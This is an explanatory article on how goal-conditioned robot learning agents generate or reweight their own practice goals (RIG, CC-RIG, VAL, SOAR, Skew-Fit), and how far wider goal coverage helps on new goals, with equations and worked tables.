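# Imagined and self-proposed training goals: how they widen goal coverage, and how far that helps on new goals

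## Goal-conditioned agents and the meaning of goal coverage

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent to reach many different goals. The agent receives the goal as an input, along with its observations of the world. For example, a robot arm might be given a photograph of a tidied table and try to make the real table match. The user picks the goal after training, so the agent has to prepare for goals that haven't been specified yet. It can practise on only some goals, and it often fails on the rest. One remedy is to let the agent propose its own practice goals, including goals it has never seen that a learned model generates. How much this helps depends on what is new about the user's goal.

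### From rewards to goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the environment is in some state, s, such as the positions of a robot's joints and the objects around it, or the latest camera image. The agent takes an action, a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. An episode is a run of these steps that ends at a time limit or a reset. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over an episode. Most methods multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so that earlier rewards count for more.

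An ordinary policy is trained on one reward function, so a second task needs a second reward function and more training. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input and gives the probability of each action a in state s. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description of what the agent should bring about, paired with a function that measures whether it has done so. The description can be an image to match, the coordinates of a block, or a sentence. A common reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step, which is called sparse because most steps give no reward.

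A goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g), estimates how well, or how soon, the policy will reach g from s. With the sparse reward and a deterministic environment, the highest possible value is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path from s to g (Park, Mann and Levine, *Dual Goal Representations*, 2025). If γ is 0.99, a goal ten steps away has a value of about 0.90, and one a hundred steps away about 0.37. The value therefore reflects how many steps away the goal is, and an agent can use it by choosing the action that leads to the state with the highest value.

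Goal-conditioned values were at first stored in a table. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced an algorithm that recorded the expected number of steps from every state, by way of every action, to every goal. A companion paper, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains that the algorithm was efficient because where a robot ends up after a step north does not depend on its goal, so one step can update the entries for all goals. This let the algorithm learn to reach changing goals from about a tenth of the data required by Q-learning, the standard method of the time. But the table grows with the square of the number of states, and a grid of 100 by 100 squares with four actions needs 400 million entries. Kaelbling also drew each new goal uniformly at random from the squares of the grid, which requires a list of them. This left open what to do in a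 world with too many states to list.

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with neural networks that take both the state s and the goal g as inputs, so that similar goals share what the networks learn. They chose to "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from".

### Learning from goals the agent missed

Many agents keep a replay buffer, which stores transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state, the goal and the reward. Training draws random batches from the buffer, so one step in the environment can be used in many updates. If the reward is sparse and the agent never reaches its goal, every reward in the buffer is the same, and the agent cannot learn from them which actions are better.

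*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the remedy that most later work builds on. Its algorithm stores each transition with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the episode did reach, recomputing the reward for that goal. If a robot tries to push a box to point A but leaves it at point B, the buffer then holds a failed attempt at A and a successful attempt at B. This relabelling requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions taken for some other purpose.

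In a toy problem, the agent had to turn one string of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard deep network solved this for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 bits with it, a space of about 10^15 states. In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box. The base algorithm solved none of these tasks, but adding relabelling made it close to perfect on all three. Relabelling worked best when the substitute goals were four or eight states reached later in the same episode, and worst when they were states picked at random from the whole of training.

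However, relabelling does not determine where the agent goes. Every goal it adds is a state the agent has already reached, perhaps by accident, and Andrychowicz and colleagues still drew the goal for each new episode from a distribution they had set. If a robot arm never touches a drawer, its data contains no transitions that can be relabelled as drawer-opening. For goals outside the recorded data, *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says "one hopes" that the value function will generalise.

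### What the training objective leaves open

That hope has to carry a good deal of weight, as the training objective makes plain. Let p(g) be the distribution of practice goals, and let J_g(π) be the probability that policy π reaches goal g by the end of an episode. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected success over practice goals, the form in which *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) states the problem:

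J(π) = E_{g ∼ p(g)} [ J_g(π) ] = Σ_g p(g) · J_g(π)

The E stands for an average over goals drawn from p, and for continuous goals the sum becomes an integral. If a goal g* has p(g*) = 0, its term in the sum is zero whatever the policy does. A policy that succeeds on every practised goal therefore has the same J as one that behaves identically except that it drives into the nearest wall when given g*, so training on J does not favour the better policy. A very small weight helps little, because if p(g) is one in 100,000, certain failure on g lowers J by at most 0.00001. With relabelling, the updates average over a mixture of goals pursued and goals reached, but the same argument holds for any goal that the mixture omits.

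An agent's behaviour on a goal it has not trained on depends on how it stores its knowledge. A table keeps its starting values for that goal, whereas a neural network gives an estimate influenced by its training on other goals, because the same weights serve all goals. Schaul and colleagues tested the quality of these estimates in two grid worlds. In a single room, they trained a network on a random half of the possible goals, and it gave useful values for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100%, the policy scored 24%, give or take 8, even though the network was given the correct values as training targets and had already met the fourth room's squares as states, though never as goals. Both sets of test goals were new, but those in the single room had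 trained goals all around them, while the fourth room of the maze contained no trained goals.

Goal coverage is how much of the space of reachable goals the practice goals span, and how evenly. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) measures it by the entropy of the goal distribution, which is highest when all goals are equally likely. If practice goals fall equally often in each of four rooms, the entropy over rooms is 2 bits. If 97% fall in one room and 1% in each of the others, it is about 0.24 bits, even though the practice goals include every room in both cases. High entropy is useful only when the goals are real states. Random arrays of pixels have high entropy but almost never form a valid image of the robot's surroundings.

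Goal coverage can determine whether training works. Andrychowicz and colleagues could at first train the pick-and-place task only by starting half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some goals were on the table and others in the air. The arm also learned faster when trained on many goals than on one, and they recommend training on many goals even when only one matters.

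### Where practice goals come from

Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* that deep goal-conditioned methods all alternate between choosing a goal and trying to reach it. The methods differ mainly in the distribution they draw goals from, which may be uniform or may favour rare states or goals of suitable difficulty, and in how much they learn from each attempt.

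Robots were setting their own goals before deep networks became dominant in the field. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) introduced an influential scheme from developmental robotics, which models machine learning on infant learning. The robot divides the space of goals into regions and tracks recent changes in its competence in each. Typically, 70% of its goals come from regions chosen in proportion to that change, 20% come from anywhere in the space, and 10% lie close to earlier goals on which it did badly. A timeout ends hopeless attempts. In tests with a many-jointed arm, a four-legged walker and an arm holding a fishing rod, the scheme learned faster than random goal selection, and the robots discovered which goals they could not reach. The scheme works only if the goal space has few dimensions, such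 as the position of a hand, and an engineer has to identify that space. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) addresses how a robot with only a camera could get such a space.

One answer uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress images and restore them. The encoder maps an image to a narrow probability distribution over short vectors, called latents, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. Training favours faithful reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its distributions stray from a standard bell curve centred on zero. The latents of real images therefore roughly fill the bell curve, so a random vector drawn from it will usually decode into a plausible new image. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) uses such draws as practice goals.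 A goal that comes from a learned model in this way is an imagined goal. The autoencoder's training does not check whether the agent can reach it.

A world model learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a chain of predicted states that can substitute for an episode. An agent can plan with these chains or, as Colas and colleagues note, train its policy on them, so it can explore and practise without moving a real robot. However, errors accumulate. If each predicted step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 40% of fifty-step chains would contain a mistake. Jordan, White and colleagues regard the models' tendency to generate invalid states, especially over many steps, as the fundamental problem with training on their predictions.

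### Four ways a goal can be new

Researchers usually test generalisation with held-out goals, which they deliberately keep out of training. A single success rate can hide very different difficulties among these goals, as it could for a robot arm trained at a table with a cup and a drawer.

The user may ask for the cup in the far left corner, a spot the arm can reach but has seldom or never practised. This is a rare goal, the case that wider practice addresses directly.

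The user may also ask for the cup to be put in the drawer, when the arm has opened the drawer in some training episodes and moved the cup in others, but has never done both in one. This is a compositional goal, meaning that the agent can reach it only by combining behaviours that never occurred together in a single training trajectory. Practising each behaviour more often does not by itself teach the agent to combine them.

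An infeasible goal is one that the agent cannot reach from the current state or that matches no real state, such as an image of a cup hanging in mid-air. Feasibility depends partly on how many steps the agent is allowed. Tarbouriech and colleagues count a goal as reliably reachable if the best policy gets there from the starting state within L steps on average, where the user sets L.

Finally, the environment may have changed. The table may now hold a mug unlike anything in training, or a lamp that was always lit when the drawer was open may now be off. Schaul and colleagues distinguish a new goal, which changes only the reward, from a new task, which may also change how the world responds to actions. An agent in a changed environment may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

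These kinds overlap, since a cup in a drawer is also a state the arm has seldom practised. Counting each failure only once requires sorting the goals in a fixed order. Goals in a changed environment come first, then infeasible goals, then compositional ones, and the rest are divided into rare and familiar.

### Counting failures by kind of goal

Once every test goal belongs to exactly one kind, the overall failure rate F follows by simple bookkeeping. Write w_k for the share of test goals of kind k, and f_k for the failure rate on that kind. Then

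F = Σ_k w_k · f_k

As a hypothetical example of how the sum behaves, suppose the test takes place in the unchanged training environment and wider practice cuts failure on rare goals from 70% to 20%.

| Kind of goal | Share of test goals | Failure rate before | Points of total failure before | Failure rate after | Points of total failure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 10% | 6.0 |
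| Rare | 25% | 70% | 17.5 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Compositional | 10% | 80% | 8.0 | 80% | 8.0 |
| Infeasible | 5% | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| All | 100% | | 36.5 | | 24.0 |

The total failure rate falls by about a third, from 36.5% to 24%. Failures in the other three rows are unchanged and add up to 19% of requests, so the agent would still fail that often even if it never failed on a rare goal.

The size of the gain also depends on the mix of goals in the test. Suppose rare goals make up 5% of the test and familiar ones 80%, with every failure rate as before. The same improvement on rare goals then lowers total failure only from 24.5% to 22%, so two experiments can report very different benefits from an identical change in the agent. Failure on familiar goals may also rise, because time spent on unusual goals leaves less for common ones. If it rose from 10% to 15% in the original mix, total failure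 would be 27% instead of 24%.

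## Drawing practice goals from a learned image model

Nair and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), has a robot practise reaching goals drawn at random from a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder trains on images the robot has recorded. It also compresses the policy's inputs and supplies the reward, so nobody has to choose goals or write a reward function for the robot.

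### The training loop

RIG proceeds as follows:

1. The robot collects images with a simple exploration policy, which in the experiments acted at random.
2. The autoencoder trains on these images. Its encoder, e, then turns any image s into a latent z = e(s).
3. The algorithm fits a bell curve to the latents of the recorded images, with a separate mean and spread for each dimension. Real latents never match the standard bell curve exactly, and the fitted curve describes them better.
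4. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a latent goal, z_g, from the fitted curve.
5. The policy receives z and z_g and chooses actions, to which the algorithm adds some random noise. The resulting transitions go into the replay buffer.
6. After each step, the algorithm updates the policy and the value function on stored transitions, having replaced the goals in half of them with fresh draws from the fitted curve.
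7. At intervals, the autoencoder trains further on a mixture of the original images and newly collected ones.

The imagined goal stays a latent during training, so it never needs to be decoded into an image. After training, the user supplies a real goal image, and the encoder turns it into the latent that the policy receives.

The further training in the last step matters because a better policy takes the robot to places that the original images did not include, and the encoder may assign those places arbitrary latents. In one test, Nair and colleagues skipped the initial training and trained the autoencoder every 3,000 steps on whatever the robot had seen so far. This also produced a good policy, so the method can work without a prepared set of images.

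### Rewarding distance between latents

The reward is the negative straight-line distance between the latent of the current image and the latent of the goal:

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

The reward is zero at the goal and falls as the latents of the current and goal images move apart, so the agent gets some information from every step, even in failed episodes.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how far an object has to move, though it would be simpler to use. Suppose a dark puck covers 100 pixels of a pale table. As long as the puck does not overlap its goal position, the current image and the goal image differ in 200 pixels, 100 where the puck is and 100 where it should be. This is true whether the puck is 5 cm or 50 cm away, so pushing it closer does not increase the reward until it starts to overlap the goal position. The robot's arm covers many more pixels than the puck, so the agent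 can also get more reward by matching the arm's pose than by moving the puck. An autoencoder with few latent dimensions has to encode the puck's position compactly, and nearby positions then tend to have nearby latents. Its training does not guarantee this, and the latent may omit a detail the user cares about.

On simulated pushing, the agent learned faster with latent distance than with pixel distance. Nair and colleagues also tried weighting each latent dimension by the encoder's certainty about it, which lets the reward be read as the probability of the goal's latent given the current image. That version did significantly worse than plain distance. They suspect that the encoder's very small variances produced enormous rewards.

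### Relabelling with imagined goals

RIG's value function, Q(z, a, z_g), scores an action a taken at latent z in pursuit of z_g. Each update reduces the squared error

[ Q(z, a, z_g) − ( r + γ · max_a′ Q(z′, a′, z_g) ) ]²

where z′ is the latent that followed the action and a′ ranges over the possible next actions. Relabelling changes z_g and r and leaves the rest of the transition as it was.

For half of its updates, RIG uses goals reached later in the same episode, as hindsight experience replay does. For the other half, it draws goals from the fitted curve, which adds goals the episode never came close to. In simulated pushing, either source alone was much better than no relabelling, and the equal mixture was best by a large margin. On the other simulated tasks in this comparison, the mixture matched or beat the alternatives.

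RIG mixes distant substitute goals with near ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that random past states made the worst substitutes, but they used those states alone, so the two results need not conflict. Nair and colleagues also tested the mixture without an autoencoder on three simulated robot tasks, drawing half the substitutes uniformly from a known goal space. With a sparse reward, the mixture consistently beat the original hindsight method, so its advantage does not depend on latent distances. The mixture also improved when the agent made more updates per step of experience, while the original method did not.

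### Results in simulation and on a real arm

In simulation, a Sawyer robot arm with seven joints had to reach a position, push one or two pucks, open a door, or pick up a ball. The autoencoder started with 100 images for reaching and 10,000 for each of the other tasks. Nair and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds and measured the final distance between the objects and their goals. They compared RIG with three earlier methods adapted to image goals, and with an oracle, an agent that received the true positions of the arm and objects. RIG beat the earlier methods on every task, and on the hardest tasks only RIG and the oracle found workable solutions. With two pucks, RIG outperformed the oracle, probably because the oracle's position-based reward could trap it in poor solutions.

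On a real Sawyer arm, RIG learned to reach from about 10,000 samples, roughly an hour of movement, and almost matched the oracle. Pushing a puck took about 25,000 samples. Over 15 test runs, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 cm from its goal with RIG (standard deviation 2.5 cm) and 14.9 cm with hindsight experience replay from raw pixels (standard deviation 5.4 cm). This difference is large compared with the variation between runs.

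RIG's lead over the earlier methods is weaker evidence about goal coverage than its size suggests. The earlier methods did not specify how to choose practice goals, so Nair and colleagues gave them real images drawn from the same distribution as the test goals. These were ideal practice goals, so RIG's lead must come from its latents, reward and relabelling. The comparison shows that imagined goals can replace goals supplied by a person. It leaves open whether they are better to pursue than images the robot has already recorded, because the relabelling and reward experiments changed how the agent learned from its attempts but not where the attempted goals came from.

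Most of the test goals were also only mildly new, since they were other arrangements of the same arm and objects on the same table. One experiment went further by training the agent with two pucks always present and testing it on scenes with zero, one or two at random. The agent performed no worse than it did with two pucks. The policy could accept these scenes without modification because an image has the same number of pixels however many objects it shows. But removing a puck also removes part of the task, and the test included no object or movement that was absent from training.

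### Why imagined goals resemble past experience

RIG fits both the autoencoder and the bell curve to images the robot has already recorded. Draws from the curve can combine familiar features in new ways, such as a puck at a position between two recorded ones, but they rarely fall far from the recorded data. In a simplified example, suppose a robot in a long corridor has a one-dimensional latent that tracks its position, and its recorded positions average 2 metres from the start with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A goal 6 metres or more from the start is at least four standard deviations above the mean, so the curve produces one about once in 30,000 draws. Such a goal may also be meaningless, because the encoder was never trained on an image from that part of the corridor.

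Action noise and missed goals sometimes lead the robot to states slightly outside its past experience, and further training of the autoencoder then includes images of those states. This can gradually widen the range of goals. But Pong and colleagues note that fitting a model to the states reached does not guarantee more varied goals, so their own method gives extra weight to rare states.

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, tested this process in environments with obstacles. Their agents saw only images of four mazes, or of a robot arm surrounded by brick walls, and trained for 4 million steps with six seeds. They measured success coverage, the share of test goals the agent could reach when those goals were spread evenly over the whole environment. They chose the settings common to all methods to suit RIG, but its success coverage still levelled off early every time,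 and it explored and controlled only a very small part of each environment. In one maze, they decoded random latents to see where the imagined goals lay, and found that RIG was stuck at the first U-turn. The policy gathered few images from beyond the bend, so the autoencoder represented that area badly and seldom proposed goals there, and the policy was therefore rarely trained to go there.

The comparison methods in this test drew goals from the same standard bell curve as RIG and differed only in which images their autoencoders trained on. Castanet and colleagues' method, DRAG, uses an extra network to give more weight to images that the autoencoder models poorly, and its random goals came to span nearly the whole maze. Since drawing goals at random worked well once the training images changed, RIG stalled because of the images its autoencoder trained on. Castanet and colleagues add that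 selecting goals by difficulty is ineffective with an ordinary autoencoder, because the autoencoder's latents badly represent the goals an agent has not mastered.

### Matching the goal to the scene

RIG can also propose impossible goals when the scene changes between episodes. If the training images include pucks of many colours, a random latent may represent a red puck when only a blue one is on the table. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with CC-RIG, which conditions each imagined goal on the first image of the episode.

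CC-RIG splits the latent into two parts. One part, the context, encodes the first image, and the other encodes the current image. The decoder receives both, but training penalizes information only in the second part. The model can therefore reconstruct images with the least penalty by storing what stays constant, such as the puck's colour and the background, in the context and using the second part for what changes, mainly the object's position. To imagine a goal, the algorithm keeps the current context and draws a new second part at random, which produces the same puck in a different place. Relabelling also keeps the context, so a transition with a blue puck never gets a goal with a red one.

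In a simulation that gave the puck a random colour in every episode, RIG never improved on its initial random policy, while CC-RIG came close to an oracle. The difference was much smaller on a real arm trained with 20 objects for about three hours. Over ten runs per condition, the median distance between object and goal was 17.1 cm for RIG and 14.0 cm for CC-RIG, with standard deviations of 8.2 and 6.9 cm. Errors measured in camera images are stronger evidence because they cover 40 runs per method, and they averaged 94 pixels for RIG and 57 for CC-RIG. On objects outside the training set, CC-RIG's median error was 11.5 cm, so it did not get noticeably worse, but ten runs are too few to conclude that it handled new objects better than familiar ones. All three medians are well above the 4.5 cm that RIG achieved with a single puck, although the set-ups differed.

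### Practising with unseen objects

Pushing an unfamiliar object resembles pushing a familiar one, but *What Can I Do Here?* (Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues, 2021) took on more varied tasks with visuomotor affordance learning, or VAL. An affordance is something a scene makes possible, such as opening a drawer. VAL first trains an image model, a generator of possible outcomes and an initial policy on about 1,000 trajectories recorded in other scenes. The image model is an autoencoder that describes images with entries from a learned codebook, so it can reproduce unfamiliar objects in more detail than CC-RIG's can. In a new scene, VAL uses the first image to generate outcomes that might be possible there, then practises reaching them.

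Khazatsky and colleagues tested VAL on a real robot arm in five scenes, each with an object that was not in the recorded data. The robot had ten practice attempts per scene, which took less than five minutes. The table gives success rates before and after this practice.

| Task | VAL before | VAL after | CC-RIG before | CC-RIG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a shoe | 12.5% | 50% | 0% | 16.6% |
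| Close a drawer | 25% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Open a drawer | 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Place an object in a tray | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Put a lid on a pot | 37.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

VAL's average failure rate fell from 67.5% to 17.5%. Its success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so each is probably based on only about eight trials, but VAL improved on every task. Khazatsky and colleagues attribute CC-RIG's failures partly to poor imagined goals and partly to near misses that further practice did not correct.

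The objects were new, but the recorded trajectories already contained successful examples of opening drawers and covering pots with similar objects. VAL's imagined goals reflected this data. Given an unfamiliar drawer with a different colour and handle, the model generated images of a red drawer, open and closed. Although the images showed the wrong drawer, they correctly showed that it could be opened and closed, which was enough to guide practice.

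In a simulated grasping experiment, Khazatsky and colleagues varied the amount of recorded data and tested the robot on unseen objects. Before practice, the robot succeeded about 35% of the time, and extra data raised this only slightly. After 150,000 steps of practice in the new scene, it succeeded about 65% of the time with the most data and 40% with the least. More recorded data therefore did little for the robot's first attempts at a new object, but helped it improve much faster with practice.

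### Image models trained on more than the robot's own data

An image model trained on data from other sources can propose outcomes the robot has never recorded. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model in a system called SOAR. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, identifies feasible tasks in the scene, and the system picks the one the robot has tried least. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then edits the current camera image to show progress towards that task. A goal-conditioned policy pursues the edited image for 20 steps before receiving the next. The vision-language model classifies the outcome, and the system retrains the policy on the attempts labelled successful.

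The image generator was trained on internet data before it was trained on robot images, so its goals did not depend on where this robot had been. Across ten real scenes that differed substantially from the policy's original training data, average success rose from 28% to 57% after the robots practised in each scene. People still had to limit what the robots practised. Without restrictions, the vision-language model proposed tasks such as opening a microwave that was out of the arm's reach, so Zhou and colleagues gave it a list of tasks the robot could physically perform.

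RIG's original design remains in use, mainly in research on exploration. DRAG keeps RIG's random draws but changes how the autoencoder is trained. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) also starts from RIG's draws, then favours candidates that appear physically plausible and within reach. In its simulations, this reduced the final distance between object and goal by 45% in reaching, but by only 10% in pushing, where Skew-Fit did better.

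Other robotics work generates goal images from instructions instead of sampling them at random. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) was an early step in this direction. It keeps RIG's latents and reward but trains a second policy to choose latent goals that fit an instruction. *GIFT* (2026) uses a diffusion model to turn the current camera image and a written instruction into a picture of the completed task, which serves as the robot's goal. Whoever writes the instructions still chooses what the robot practises. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) also concerns synthesised goal images for robot manipulation.

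## Favouring rarely visited states

Skew-Fit, the method of Pong and colleagues, counters RIG's bias towards familiar goals by giving rare states extra weight before fitting its generative model. Rare states then become practice goals more often, so the agent visits them more often, and goals sampled from the next model cover a wider range. MEGA, also from 2020, sends the agent straight to the rarest goal it can find in the agent's record of past states.

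### Diverse goals, reliably reached

Pong and colleagues want an agent that can go to any state a user names. They express this as maximising the mutual information between G, the goal of an episode, and S, the state in which the episode ends. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and it splits in two equivalent ways:

I(S; G) = H(S) − H(S | G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

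H is entropy, and H(G | S) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the final state is known. The first split describes the desired behaviour. The agent should end up in many different states, so H(S) should be high, but its final state should be predictable from the goal. This is hard to optimise directly because H(S) depends on both the policy and the environment. The second split is more manageable. The agent has to set diverse goals and reach them so reliably that the goal can be inferred from the final state.

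Suppose the goals are the four rooms of a building. An agent that chooses each room as its goal equally often and always gets there has an H(G) of 2 bits and an H(G | S) of zero, so it scores 2 bits, the maximum. If it chooses the rooms equally often but never leaves the first one, the final state gives no information about the goal, so H(G | S) is also 2 bits and the score is zero. An agent that always chooses the same room scores zero, however reliably it gets there, because H(G) is zero.

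Ordinary goal-conditioned training already lowers H(G | S), since a perfect policy ends every episode at its goal. Pong and colleagues could therefore keep an existing training method and concentrate on H(G). They argue that rewarding an agent for visiting novel states is not enough, because the agent forgets old states as it moves on to new ones and has no input through which a user could ask it to go back.

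### Reweighting past states

H(G) is highest when all valid states are equally likely to be goals. For a robot with a camera, nobody has a list of valid images to draw from, but the robot does have the images it has recorded. If it visits state s with frequency p(s), then weighting each recorded state by 1/p(s) makes the record count as if all states were equally common. Fitting a model q to the uniform distribution U means maximising

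E_{s ∼ U} [ log q(s) ] = E_{s ∼ p} [ (U(s) / p(s)) · log q(s) ]

and U(s) is the same constant for every valid state, so only the factor 1/p(s) matters.

Computing p(s) exactly would require an accurate model of both the environment and the policy. Skew-Fit instead uses q_t(s), the density that its own generative model from the previous round assigns to the state, and adjusts the strength of the correction with an exponent α:

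w(s) = q_t(s)^α, with α normally between −1 and 0

At α = −1 the correction is complete, and at α = 0 it has no effect. Values in between widen the goals more slowly but rely less on accurate densities. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent draws goals from the current model, pursues them and records the states it reaches.
2. The algorithm computes w(s) for each recorded state and divides by the total, which turns the weights into probabilities.
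3. It resamples the recorded states with those probabilities, so rare states appear more often.
4. It fits the next model to the resampled states.

Multiplying each state's contribution to the training update by its weight would have much the same effect on average as resampling, but a single very rare state could then dominate an update. Pong and colleagues compared the two approaches on images of a door collected by a random policy, most of which showed the door closed. With strong corrections, multiplying by the weights made the updates extremely erratic, while resampling kept them about as steady as ordinary training. On a balanced set of images, Skew-Fit closed about four-fifths of the gap in score between a model trained normally on the unbalanced images and one trained on balanced images.

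As an example, suppose an agent visits three states 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and its model has learned these frequencies exactly. After resampling, each state's share is proportional to p · p^α, or p^(1+α). With α = −1, each state gets a third of the goals immediately. With α = −0.5, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the frequencies, which gives about 70%, 22% and 7%. If the agent reaches every goal it sets, these shares become the visit frequencies for the next round:

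| Round (α = −0.5) | Common state | Less common state | Rare state | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.52 bits |
| 1 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 1.12 bits |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 17% | 1.44 bits |
| 3 | 43% | 32% | 25% | 1.55 bits |
| Even split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits |

A fourth state that the agent had never visited would stay at 0% in every row, because the record would contain no example of it to resample. As with RIG, the agent still has to find new states by accident. Reweighting then makes those states more likely to be chosen as goals, so a robot that once bumped a door open can start practising with the door.

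### When the goals become uniform

Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to an even spread over all valid states under certain conditions. The central step of the proof concerns a single round. Let H(α) be the entropy of the resampled states. At α = 0, where resampling changes nothing, its slope is

dH/dα = −Cov [ log p(s), log q_t(s) ]

with the covariance taken over the states the agent visits. If the model tends to assign higher densities to the states that the agent visits more often, the covariance is positive and the slope is negative. Moving α slightly below zero then raises the entropy. The model's densities can therefore be wrong, as long as their logarithms correlate positively with those of the true frequencies. If each round raises the entropy unless the spread is already even, and small changes in the goals cause only small changes in the states reached and the next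 model, the entropy climbs to its maximum.

For an exact model, any α from −1 up to but not including 0 leads to an even spread. When the model is inexact, the proof guarantees only that some sufficiently small correction works, without giving a safe value of α.

The proof also requires full support, meaning the agent has some chance of ending up in every valid state. Occasional random actions provide this in principle if the environment allows travel between any two states. The states the agent reaches must also be at least as varied as its goals, and each round must supply unlimited samples.

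The guarantee of full support is also weaker in practice because no real agent has unlimited samples. If random actions reach the far end of a maze once in a million episodes, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of never seeing it. The requirement for varied outcomes is likely to fail early in training, because a policy that has not yet learned to follow its goals may stay near the start whatever goal it is given. The correlation between densities and visits is also doubtful then. Pong and colleagues found that the autoencoder's density estimates were inaccurate early on and kept changing, so in the image tasks they trained the autoencoder without reweighting for the first 5,000 steps.

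The weights can also be unstable later. Castanet and colleagues interpret Skew-Fit as a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the mixture of data that it currently handles worst, with a penalty for departing from the recorded mixture. If λ is the size of the penalty, the exact solution weights each image by exp(loss/λ). For a loss of −log q(s), this equals q(s)^(−1/λ), which is Skew-Fit's weight with α = −1/λ. These weights can change abruptly when the model changes slightly, and similar images don't necessarily get similar weights. Their own method, DRAG, uses an extra network to produce smoother weights.

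### Skew-Fit in simulation and on a real door

Pong and colleagues first tested goal setting alone, using a simulated policy that was already nearly perfect. In a four-room environment measuring 11 by 11 units, the agent reached each goal with a small random error (standard deviation 0.06 units). These errors were too small to carry it from room to room, so it had to set goals progressively farther from the start. With reweighting (α = −1), the goals soon covered the four rooms almost evenly, whereas most stayed near the start without it. The experiment supports the theory when the policy behaves much as the proof assumes.

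In the next test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk through a labyrinth while choosing its own goal positions on the floor. Only Skew-Fit, of the six methods tested, made significant progress. The competing goal-setting methods mostly chose goals close to the start. However, the labyrinth run used α = −2.5, which is outside the range that the proof for exact densities covers. With exact densities, this setting would give the three states in the earlier example shares of about 0.1%, 4% and 96%, so most practice would go to the rarest state. This result is therefore evidence for favouring rare states, but not specifically for aiming at an even spread.

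Skew-Fit was compared with RIG and several other methods on image-based tasks in which a simulated arm had to open a door, push a puck or lift an object. The test goals were spread evenly over all valid states. For a fair comparison, RIG and Skew-Fit both trained their autoencoders during practice, without images prepared in advance. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) reports final distances between object and goal of 4.9 cm with Skew-Fit and 7.7 cm with RIG in pushing, and 1.8 cm with Skew-Fit and 3.7 cm with RIG in lifting.

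The difference may come from the goals each method practised. RIG's model kept proposing a closed door, an object in the same place and a puck that was often at its starting position. Skew-Fit's goals included different door angles, varied puck positions and objects in the air. In the lifting task, the other methods picked up the object at a nearly constant rate throughout training, while Skew-Fit's rate increased after a few early successes. Three-quarters of the test goals in that task had the object in the air, so most of them were goals that RIG seldom practised.

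Skew-Fit changes the goals the agent pursues, the goals used for relabelling and the images on which the autoencoder trains, and the comparison with RIG does not separate the effects of these changes. The comparison also does not show that imagined goals are necessary. Skew-Fit can draw its goals either from the model or directly from the reweighted record, and Pong and colleagues found that both worked well. They used recorded images for the lifting task and the simulated and real door tasks, and model-generated goals only for the pushing task.

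On the real robot, Pong and colleagues trained one agent with each method to open a door to different angles, without a hand-written reward or any resets of the arm or door. They tested the agents on five goals every seven and a half minutes. RIG only began to open the door after about five hours. Skew-Fit opened it occasionally after three hours and almost always succeeded after about five and a half, with a final success rate of 95%. These results show that the approach can work on a physical robot, but one run per method is too few to measure how much the learning time varies.

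Mendonca and colleagues later tested Skew-Fit on harder image goals. It succeeded on about 16% of the goals in a scene with a robot arm, two bins and two blocks, and on 0.2% in a simulated kitchen. They ran the original implementation, which differs from their own agent in both how it learns and how it explores, so these failures may not be due to how Skew-Fit chooses goals.

### Going straight to the rarest goal

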